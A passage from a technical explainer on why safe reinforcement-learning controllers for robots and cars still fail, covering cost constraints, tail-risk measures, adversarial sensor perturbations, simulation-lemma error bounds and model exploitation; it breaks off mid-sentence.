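# Why safe reinforcement-learning policies still fail, and how to find their failures before deployment

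## Policies, models and what counts as a failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, drones and cars, where a bad action can wreck the machine or injure someone. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning therefore adds limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the subfield's goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, during training and after deployment. A controller that met its constraints in training can still fail in use, so engineers also test the finished controller, mostly in simulation, by looking for conditions under which it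 fails.

### States, actions and policies

The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the controller does in response. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the state can be a list of 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rate of turn, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. The action is a target position for each joint, and the controller sends a new action 50 times a second. A *policy*, written π, is the trained rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the episode.

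After each action the system moves to a new state, and the *reward* r(s, a) scores the action a taken in state s. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total usually includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

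The running example is a made-up one in which a car travels at 20 m/s towards a wall. The state consists of the car's distance from the wall and its speed, and the policy has two actions, to hold the speed or to brake fully. The reward is one point per metre covered, so stopping closer to the wall earns more. In the model used for training, full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second, so it stops in 2.5 seconds. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 / 16 = 25 m. The trained policy starts to brake when the distance falls to 26 m, so its rollout in the model ends with the car stopped 1 m short of the wall.

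### The constrained problem

That reward does not account for crashes. The engineer could subtract points for each one, but would have to express the penalty in metres of progress, and setting it too low would make crashing worthwhile. Safe reinforcement learning instead measures harm separately, with a second function called the *cost*, c(s, a), and sets a limit on it in training. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from robotics, where the cost can represent collisions with obstacles while the reward encourages the robot to reach its goal.

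Both quantities are expected discounted totals over a rollout:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Training then has to solve:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

E denotes the average over any randomness in the starting state, the system's response, and the policy's choice of actions. The *cost budget* d is the highest expected total of safety violations that the constraint allows. If c is 1 at every step in which the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, C(π) is the expected discounted number of such steps, and d has the same unit.

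A Markov decision process with such costs and budgets is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Altman also proved that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy needs no memory of the past, though it may have to choose actions at random. Randomness helps because mixing a bold action with a cautious one can use up the budget exactly, when either alone would exceed it or leave some unused. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) posed the same problem for policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, with any number of cost functions and a separate limit for each.

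Small problems with a known model yield to linear programming. For larger ones a common method is to give the cost a price λ and train the policy on the combined reward r − λc. After each round the algorithm compares the policy's cost with the budget and updates the price:

λ ← λ + α (C(π) − d)

where α is a small step size and λ never drops below zero. Overspending raises the price of harm and makes the next policy more careful; underspending lowers it. The algorithm thus searches for the exchange rate between metres and crashes that the engineer could not name in advance.

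*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a limit on expected total cost among the most popular safety constraints. The reason it gives has more to do with convenience than safety, since total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward and the same methods can estimate both. A stricter alternative is a limit that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque for a robot's motors, which can be permanently damaged if the limit is exceeded even once. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such hard limits as difficult for learning algorithms. Engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that intercepts unsafe actions before the machine carries them out.

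### Two kinds of model

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but a real car can make few errors safely. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *World Model for Robot Learning* that reinforcement learning on physical robots is often slow, expensive, hard to reset and potentially unsafe. Training therefore takes place mostly in a *model*, meaning any approximate description of how the real system responds to actions.

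A *physics simulator* is a model written from the equations of physics. The braking model above is a tiny one whose only adjustable parameter is the deceleration, 8 m/s². Simulators for robots need masses, friction coefficients, rules for contact between bodies, numerical settings such as the time step, and a description of what the sensors report. Even the hand-written physics involves compromises. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, treats contacts as slightly soft, which keeps the calculation smooth but lets solid objects sink a little into each other. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, notes that this is harmless in many tasks, but in one such as pushing a peg into a tight hole, the simulated part may slide in where a real one would jam.

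A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained on recordings. For the car, it would take the current distance, speed and brake command and predict the distance and speed a moment later, without using an equation of motion. To produce a rollout, the network uses each predicted state as input for the next prediction. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined one such system, the Robotic World Model for ANYmal D. Its network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state. The policy trains on stretches of 100 predicted steps, or two seconds of walking.

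Many researchers call a learned simulator a *world model*. The term is also used more broadly, but for robotics Hou and colleagues limit it to models whose predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that can inform a decision, which excludes networks that only generate plausible video. Some world models predict camera images, while others predict a list of physical quantities or a compressed internal code. The boundary between world models and physics simulators is not sharp. Singh notes that engineers who simulate ANYmal have long put a learned model of its motors inside an otherwise hand-written simulator.

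Speed is one reason to train on either kind. According to *Physical AI*, Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both the physics and the training on one graphics processor, was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than pipelines that simulate on an ordinary processor. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a successor, reports that training time fell from days to hours. Some four-legged robots have learned to walk in minutes of computation. Learned simulators can be faster still. MeshGraphNets, a network that predicts the motion of cloth, fluids and deformable solids, ran 10 to 100 times faster than the conventional solvers that produced its training data.

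The other reason is that crashes in simulation do no damage. As and colleagues point out that training in simulation lets a policy learn from interactions that would be catastrophic in reality. A simulator can also return to a saved state, so an engineer can do what no physical test track allows: stage the same slip a thousand times, or replay one moment with a different action or friction coefficient and see what changes.

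Engineers use a learned simulator when they cannot easily write down the physics, or when they have recordings but no good simulator. But its errors are somewhat harder to diagnose than those of a physics simulator. *Physical AI* explains that an error in a physics simulator usually has a specific cause, such as a wrong parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, whereas an error in a learned simulator is spread across the network's weights and is detected mainly by comparison with measurements of the real system.

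### Specifications and margins

A budget limits an average over many rollouts, but an engineer testing a finished policy needs to judge each rollout separately. To do this, the engineer uses a *specification*, a precise statement of what must always or never happen. A *failure* is a rollout that violates the specification. For the car, the specification is that the distance to the wall always stays above zero.

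Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language that adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a version for continuous measurements in which every basic statement compares a measured quantity with a threshold. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Rules like this, which forbid a bad event, are useful to testers because a single recorded rollout is enough to prove a violation.

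The same formula also gives a number, the *robustness margin*, which is positive when a rollout complied with the specification and negative when it violated it. Its size measures by how much. Each basic statement's value is the difference between the measurement and its threshold. The formula's operators then combine these values: "or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "always" takes the smallest value over time.

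Suppose two aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically. They exceed the horizontal threshold by 300 feet and fall short of the vertical one by 40. Either separation is enough, so the value at that moment is the larger of +300 and −40, which is +300. Later they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, which gives −50 and +30, so the value is +30. If the value is never lower, the margin of the whole rollout is +30 feet.

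This example also shows a weakness that Corso and colleagues mention. Quantities with large values can dominate the margin, and 30 feet of vertical separation is not obviously comparable with 30 feet of horizontal separation.

For the car, the margin is the distance between the wall and the point where the car stops, and it is negative if the car would have stopped beyond the wall. The trained policy has a margin of +1 m. A policy that braked at 24 m would have a margin of −1 m. The margin is more useful to a tester than a pass or fail result because a search for failures can move toward cases where the margin is smaller. But it measures only what the specification mentions. The car satisfies a rule about the wall even if it stops so abruptly that the driver behind runs into it.

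### Three questions about a finished policy

So far the car has had one rollout, in ideal conditions, but a tester wants to know what happens when conditions vary. *Disturbances* are the conditions the tester may vary. An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. A *disturbance model* is a probability distribution over disturbances, which engineers build from expert knowledge or data. A disturbance can be one number fixed for the whole rollout or a sequence with a new value at every step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

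Suppose the car's distance sensor has an error of e metres that stays constant during a rollout. If the sensor overestimates the distance by e, the policy starts to brake at 26 − e metres, and the margin becomes 1 − e. The disturbance model is a normal distribution for e with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a metre. The tester can then ask three questions.

One example is enough to show that the policy can fail, such as e = 1.5, where the margin is −0.5 m. Searching for such an example is called *falsification*. Falsification by itself does not guarantee that there are no failures, even when the search finds none.

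The car fails at every error above 1 m. Testers of complicated systems can rarely map the whole failure region, and many look instead for the most likely failure, which for the car is an error just over 1 m. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the region unexplored.

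Under the disturbance model, the disturbance has a 2.3% probability of exceeding 1 m, so the car hits the wall in about one rollout in 44. This failure rate depends on both the policy and the disturbance model. If the standard deviation were 1 m instead of 0.5 m, the failure region would stay the same, but the probability of failure would rise to about 16%.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for focusing on estimating the probability of failure, since a method that does this also finds failures and can then identify the most likely one. That is sound when the tester can run enough rollouts and trusts the disturbance model. A regulator who must decide whether to license the car needs the probability estimate, but an engineer who wants a bug to fix this week may need only a single failure.

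Simple algebra was enough for the car, but when the policy is a large neural network, nobody can find the region of failure by inspecting the weights. Testers therefore usually treat the system as a black box. They choose disturbances, run the rollout and look at the margin.

A policy trained to be safe can still fail for two reasons. First, the constraint limits expected cost, which is an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Second, training enforces the constraint, C(π) ≤ d, on a simulated system, and the real system may behave differently.

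## What a safety constraint leaves unprotected, even with a perfect model

A limit on expected cost can allow a policy that crashes, even if the training model is exact and the policy meets the same physics in use as in training. Suppose an episode costs 1 if it has a collision and 0 otherwise, and the limit is an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, ignoring discounting. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes has an expected cost of 0.001, a tenth of the limit, so it satisfies the constraint even though it crashes about 1,000 times over a million episodes.

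Training may even push the crash rate up to the limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the best permitted policy is exactly at the limit if some policy over the limit earns more reward than every policy within it. If braking later earns the car more points but causes occasional crashes, the best permitted policy crashes at the limit of one in 100 episodes, or 10,000 in a million.

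An average also hides how the violations are distributed. A common limit in the field's benchmarks is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A policy can meet this limit by being unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or by being safe throughout 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the other one.

### Limits on the worst episodes

One alternative is to limit a quantile, for example by requiring that at least 99% of episodes have a total cost below some threshold. The policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes also meets this constraint, however bad the crashes are, because 99.9% of its episodes have zero cost.

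*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, write it for a random total cost Z as

CVaR_ε(Z) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with τ running from 1 − ε to 1,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the cost that a fraction τ of episodes do not exceed. With ε = 0.01, the worst 1% of a million episodes are 10,000 episodes. They include all 1,000 crashes, so their mean cost is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1. That is a hundred times the overall mean and ten times the budget, and the policy now fails.

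When every crash has the same cost, however, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a smaller budget for expected cost. CVaR is at most the mean cost divided by ε, and in this example the two are equal. A CVaR limit of 0.01 therefore limits the expected cost to 0.0001, or one crash in 10,000 episodes. CVaR adds information when costs differ in size. A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has the same mean cost as a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100, but their CVaRs at ε = 0.01 are 1 and 100.

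Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the average and add a margin for the tail. They take the samples whose cost exceeds the mean and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, shows that the part of a distribution above a high enough threshold approaches this shape, which has only two parameters. They then take a quantile q of the fitted curve and require

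C(π) + q ≤ d

instead of C(π) ≤ d. A heavier tail gives a larger q and so a stricter limit on the mean. Their algorithm, EVO, also replays samples with extreme costs or rewards more often during training. Because such samples are scarce, it reuses reweighted ones from earlier versions of the policy.

The tests covered eight simulated tasks in which robots navigate around hazards and boundaries or run under a speed limit, each with a cost limit of 25. Gao and colleagues report that EVO soon met the cost limit and then had zero violations for the rest of training, meaning that its average cost stayed below 25. Constrained Policy Optimization, the expected-cost method from 2017, exceeded the cost limit on one navigation task but earned more reward there. In the running tasks, each step above the speed limit costs 1, so a policy with zero violations may still speed for 24 steps per episode.

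The theory behind EVO also guarantees only that the updated policy's *expected* cost meets the constraint. Gao and colleagues lower q whenever the average cost is below the limit, so a policy well below it gets little extra protection. They also fit the tail to only about 20 samples. Twenty episodes of the policy that crashes once in 1,000 have a 2% chance of including a crash, and a curve fitted to mild violations cannot predict a different kind of accident. Extreme costs become rarer as training succeeds, which makes the shortage of samples worse.

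Keswani and colleagues constrain CVaR directly. They train a neural network to predict the quantiles of future cost instead of its mean, and average the upper quantiles to estimate CVaR. Training penalises the policy by λ times this estimate. λ rises when the CVaR measured over recent episodes, rather than the predicted CVaR, exceeds the limit. They also add random noise when training the networks that predict reward (the "Langevin" in the method's name), to keep them from settling on solutions that generalise poorly.

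On ten benchmark tasks, again with a limit of 25, this method kept the average cost below the limit on all of them and had the lowest average on seven, counting one tie. But on two tasks, some results must have exceeded the limit. The cost was 12.5 ± 23.4 on a speed-limit task with a one-legged robot called Hopper, and 19.2 ± 20.2 on a task of circling within a boundary. Costs cannot be negative, and results that all lay between 0 and 25 could not spread that widely. Keswani and colleagues also ran tests in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, with a limit of 0.1 for collisions and driving off the road. No method met it, which they attribute to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

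The main experiments use ε = 0.5, which covers the worst half of episodes. At that setting, the policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes has a CVaR of 0.002 and again passes. A smaller ε would catch it, but CVaR would be harder to estimate. Keswani and colleagues bound the error in CVaR by the typical error in the predicted quantiles divided by √ε, which makes the bound about seven times looser at ε = 0.01 than at 0.5. They tested values down to 0.2 and found that smaller values lowered the average cost while rewards stayed competitive.

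### When an average is enough

An expected-cost limit is reasonable when each violation does little harm and the harm adds up. If a warehouse robot sometimes brushes against a padded barrier, its owner cares about the yearly repair bill, so two policies with the same average are equally good. An average also takes fewer episodes to estimate than a tail does. Tail methods don't always perform better, either. On the circling task mentioned above, a conventional method that penalizes expected cost earned a reward of 69.6 at a cost of 4.0, while the CVaR method of Keswani and colleagues earned 46.7 at a cost of 19.2.

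Some of the violations a budget allows may be unnecessary, though. *SMC-ES* (2026) presents a way to produce formally verified policies and compares them on five speed-limit tasks with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalizes expected cost. PPO-Lagrangian had between 4.9 and 27.7 violations, while the verified policies had none and earned more reward on three of the tasks.

For a crash that destroys the car, the engineer could still constrain the average but lower the limit, or penalize severe crashes more heavily. But confirming an average of one crash per million episodes takes more rollouts than many training runs contain.

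### Hazards missing from the cost or the training

Average and tail measures of cost both miss any harm that the cost signal leaves out. In the speed-limit tasks, only speeding counts as a cost, so a robot that falls over at low speed adds nothing to the total. Safety filters, often called shields, can also leave hazards out. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests on simulated carts and quadrotors where the filter protects only some of the constraints that the benchmark scores. The paper therefore reports violations of the protected constraints separately from violations of any constraint.

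Even a complete cost signal can correct the policy only in states that training visits. Gao and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, or roughly 10,000 full-length episodes. A hazard that arises in one episode per million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a run of that length. A perfect model would simulate the hazard correctly if a rollout reached it, but if none does, the policy's action there depends on how the network extrapolates from other states.

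The choice of starting states has a similar effect. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* notes that its benchmark silently replaced the chosen starting range for quadrotors with default values. As a result, about a third of the two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones began outside the angle constraint, so their average cost reflects the starting range as much as the policy.

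### Safe policies under disturbance

Training runs can also leave out disturbances such as sensor noise, wind or other drivers, even when the model describes the car's response to braking exactly. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, object that the standard constrained formulation treats the agent as the only cause of change. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers react to it and one may refuse to yield.

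Liu and colleagues measured how much harm small errors in observations can do. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train policies for simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots, then altered each number in the observations by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others. In one task, the car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Its average cost was 0.16 per episode with unaltered observations. The average rose to 184 when an attack searched the permitted range at every step for the observation that would lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost.

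An attack that searched for the highest predicted *reward* raised the cost just as much, and the car's reward rose too, from 561 to 625. The best policy within the budget earns the most reward possible without exceeding it, so any policy that earns more must exceed the budget. An operator who watched only the reward would see an improvement. An older attack, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible, was effective at lowering reward but largely failed to raise the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the poorly performing robot may stay away from the dangerous region.

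Training with random noise did not protect the car, and its cost under attack was still 184. Training against the attacks brought the cost close to zero, but lowered the reward without attacks by about 10%, and by about 40% on a task where the car had to circle within a boundary.

These are worst cases computed from the policy's own network. The experiments show that dangerous observations exist very close to normal ones, but not how often ordinary sensor noise would produce them. A deliberate attacker may need less knowledge than Liu and colleagues used. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that recordings of a controller behaving safely were enough to construct an attack on it, without access to its weights.

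Random errors in the actions seem to do less harm, at least while they are small. *EpiFlow* (2026) reports tests on boat navigation and two running robots, with perturbations of 5%, 10% and 20% of the largest allowed action. Costs rose only mildly under small to moderate perturbations, while rewards fell more. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports results for a running robot trained with different levels of random noise on every action. The robot fell 164 times on average without noise and 182 times at a noise level of 0.05, a difference well within the variation between runs. The average rose to 388 falls at 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20.

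*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) builds disturbances into the objective. The policy trains against an adversary that observes each action before choosing a disturbance. A safety value caps the reward the policy can accumulate. This value depends on the smallest future margin rather than a sum of costs, so good moments cannot offset a bad one. Rao and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, the policy stays safe at all times once training has converged. When they use neural networks, they report near-zero violations.

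### Keeping more safe actions available

A simpler remedy needs no adversary. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms pay the policy a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its choice of action is, mainly to encourage exploration. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that this bonus, combined with a penalty for failure, also drives the policy away from danger. Their objective is to

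maximise J(π) + α S(π) − p ρ(π),

where S is the expected discounted total of entropy, ρ measures failures in the same way, and p is the penalty. The factor α, called the temperature, sets the value of entropy.

An action is *viable* if the system can still avoid failure forever after taking it. In a state with four viable actions, the policy's entropy can reach ln 4 (1.39). Beside a cliff, where one of the four actions leads over the edge, a safe policy's entropy can reach at most ln 3 (1.10). The policy therefore gains by staying where more of its actions are viable, which makes an error in its action less likely to be fatal.

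To test this, Massiani and colleagues trained policies without noise, then ran each policy with random noise added to its most probable actions. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards an angle that its weak motor could not hold, and counted a fall past 90° as a failure. With noise of up to half the maximum control input, policies trained at α = 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, and those trained at α = 0.5 avoided it in practically all. For Hopper, with noise of up to half its control range, the success rate was 31% at α = 0.1 and 95% at α = 0.9.

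The added robustness lowered the return. The pendulum leaned less, and Hopper moved more slowly and in some runs learned to stand still. The entropy bonus also competes with the penalty, and a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty p, so the engineer has to raise the temperature and p together. Massiani and colleagues proved that, without noise, a large enough penalty makes the most probable actions safe. Their evidence that these actions also withstand noise is experimental, and they leave a formal account to future work.

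## How errors in the model become failures of the policy

Even with an exact model, a policy can fail because its constraint tolerates some failures or its training left out some situations. In practice, the model is also wrong. Suppose the real car brakes at 7 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² in the model. From 20 m/s, it needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 m to stop, but the policy still starts to brake 26 m from the wall. The square of the speed falls by 2 × 7 × 26 = 364, from 400 to 36, so the car hits the wall at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

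### How errors add up

A model can look accurate from one step to the next and still be far off by the end of a rollout. If the braking model predicts the car's state 50 times a second, the wrong deceleration puts the speed off by 0.02 m/s and the distance off by 0.2 mm after one step. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so the errors accumulate. After 100 steps, or two seconds, the predicted car has 2 m left and is moving at 4 m/s, while the real car has reached the wall. The distance error grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is now 10,000 times as large as it was after the first step.

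This growth is called *compounding error*, and the *simulation lemma* limits how much it can distort the value of a policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Let V be the expected discounted reward of a policy from some state in the real system, and V̂ the same quantity in the model. The lemma needs two measures of model error:

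- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a single step.
- ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state. For one state and action, it adds up the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. The sum is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 if the two distributions do not overlap at all.

If V_max is the highest possible value, then for every policy and every starting state

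|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_P V_max/(2(1−γ)).

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Writing this once for the real system and once for the model, and subtracting, leaves three sources of error. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The model also weights the future values with the wrong probabilities, which adds at most γ ε_P V_max/2. (The factor of a half appears because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so one can measure all values from the midpoint of the scale without changing the difference.) Finally, the model has the wrong value for the next state itself. If D is the largest value error in any state, then

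D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P V_max/2 + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and with rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is also 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly and has ε_P = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 on a scale of 100. This ε_P means the model puts at most half a percent of the probability on the wrong states. With γ = 0.9, the same model error gives a bound of 0.45 on a scale of 10.

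The effect of errors in the predicted state thus grows with the square of the horizon, while the effect of errors in the reward grows only linearly. Luo and colleagues say this is why some algorithms limit rollouts in a learned model to fewer than ten steps.

### A tighter bound, and a factor of two

Part of that 49.5 comes from the proof rather than the model. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the recursion adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, regardless of how much the model has already misplaced. At half a percent per step, the total after 300 steps would be 150%, which is impossible.

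Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions over states. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of the overlap survives, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_P/2)ᵗ is left. In the example that is 61% after 100 steps and 22% after 300. Adding up the possible loss of reward over all steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2)).

For the same model, the new bound is 33.1, compared with 49.5 for the old one. The difference grows with the model error. When ε_P is just above 0.02, the old bound exceeds 100, the full range of the scale, so it rules nothing out, while the new bound is about 50.

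Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of systems that differ by exactly this amount, so no better bound is possible from the same information. Suppose the model predicts that a walking robot will stay upright forever and earn 1 point per step, but the real robot has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall. The predicted value is 100 and the real value is 66.9. The lemma also covers costs. If every step the robot spends on the ground after a fall costs 1, the model predicts a cost of zero, while the real expected cost is 33.1.

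Both bounds compare one policy in two systems, but training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. This can double the loss, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue a worse one, each by up to 33.1 points. If the worse policy then has the higher predicted value, the engineer may deploy a policy that is up to 66.2 points below the best.

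### When the bounds are too loose

An engineer can rarely quantify ε_P, the worst error over all states and actions. Luo and colleagues note that it is hard to assess in practice, since a test on recordings measures only the average error on the data.

The measure also fails for deterministic systems. After one step of braking, the model predicts a speed of 19.84 m/s, and the real car's speed is 19.86 m/s. The model and the real system each put all their probability on a single speed, so any difference between the two speeds, large or small, makes ε_P equal to 2, and even the tight bound is 99 on a scale of 100.

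A remedy that Luo and colleagues describe is to measure how *far* the predicted probability lies from the real one, a quantity known as the Wasserstein distance. The analysis then also needs a constant K, the largest factor by which one step of the model can push two nearby states apart. If a single step adds an error of at most ε, the error after n steps is at most

ε (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Over a hundred time steps, the one-step error can be multiplied by at most 20 if K = 0.95, but by as much as 2,600 if K = 1.05. Legged robots are a difficult case because a foot that just clears a step soon leads to a very different state from one that just catches it.

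Safety constraints require an even more accurate model, because their cost budgets are small. Suppose γ is 0.99, each unsafe step costs 1 and the model predicts no unsafe steps. The bounds then guarantee a real expected cost below 1 only if the model misplaces no more than about 0.01% of the probability at any step. The bounds show why long horizons are dangerous. They can certify small systems with short horizons, but not a neural network that predicts the motion of a robot over hundreds of steps.

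### States that the data never covered

A learned model is most accurate near its training data, but a new policy may take actions far from that data. Suppose the engineer had learned the braking model from recordings of ordinary drivers, who never press the pedal more than halfway. In the recordings, deceleration is proportional to pedal pressure and reaches 4 m/s² at half pressure. The model would naturally predict 8 m/s² at full pressure, but the real tyres start to slide at 7 m/s². The model fits every recording perfectly, yet the trained policy can stop only by pressing the pedal harder than any of the recorded drivers did.

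Luo and colleagues give a second version of the simulation lemma that takes this into account. It replaces the worst-case model error with ε_m, the average error on the recorded data, which an engineer can estimate. In exchange it needs a second term for ε_π, the largest difference in any state between the new policy's choice of action and that of the policy that collected the data:

|V − V̂| ≤ √2 γ R_max √ε_m/(1−γ)² + 2√2 R_max √ε_π/(1−γ)².

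R_max is the largest reward, and both errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible return, 100, unless ε_π is below 0.0000125. If both policies draw their actions from normal distributions of the same width, staying below that limit means the new policy can shift its average action by no more than 0.005 standard deviations, which is far less than useful training changes a policy.

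Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect on cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained models on data gathered while a controller was pursuing the task, then tested them on states spread over the whole range. As training went on, the models' error on these states grew rapidly. Data collected while pursuing a goal tends to cluster along the routes towards it, which saves effort but leaves much of the range unexplored.

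More data of the same kind does not help if the model's form is wrong. A million more recordings of gentle braking would confirm the straight line. A physics simulator has the same weakness if engineers tuned its friction on slow movements and the policy then learns fast ones.

### Errors that training selects

Training favours the model's optimistic errors over its pessimistic ones, so errors that average to zero can still make the policy fail. Suppose the road has two lanes, and the real car brakes at 7 m/s² in both. The model predicts 8 m/s² in the left lane and 6 m/s² in the right, so its average error is zero. In the model, the car can stop a metre short of the wall in either lane, but it can brake later in the left lane and so cover the distance sooner, which earns more discounted reward. The trained policy therefore moves to the left lane, brakes 26 m from the wall and crashes every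 time. Because the policy avoids the right lane, the pessimistic error there does not offset the optimistic one.

Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose several policies all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 among three policies, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, so a longer search raises the highest estimate without finding a better policy.

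Fresh data would expose random errors like these. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) describe a more persistent error, a systematic bias in the model that is small on the historical data and large on the decisions the optimiser tends to choose. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and built the data so that no assignment could raise expected employment above that of a random one. The usual method is to fit a model, choose the assignment it rates highest and use a model again to estimate the benefit. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of around 60%.

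Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75% with such methods. The simulation shows that a model-based estimate could not have been used to distinguish a real gain from a spurious one. It does not show that the reported gains were false, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that do not rely on a model. Bastani and colleagues also prove that choosing with one model and evaluating with a separately trained one does not necessarily help, because both can share the same bias. The equivalent mistake in reinforcement learning is to judge a policy by its performance in the simulator it was trained in, or in a second one built on the same assumptions.

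In reinforcement learning, this effect is called *model exploitation*: a policy gains predicted reward, or apparent safety, from model errors that favour it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) expresses it as the amount by which the return in the model exceeds the return in reality. Ordinary training can cause it without any intent to exploit the model. When a policy learns on the real system, an action that only seemed promising soon earns a poor reward and becomes less likely. A fixed model keeps returning the same falsely high reward, so training reinforces the action.

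*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a good enough model could rule this out. The paper calls a model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher value in the model has the lower value in reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that every imperfect model is exploitable once policies can vary continuously, except for models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. This is because some small change of policy raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, unless every small change that raises the predicted value also raises the real one. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

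This definition counts even a negligible reversal, so the theorem alone is no cause for alarm. The paper therefore also works out when a *large* reversal is impossible. If a policy's lead over another must exceed b points in the model, and the other's lead must exceed b points in reality, no such pair exists as long as
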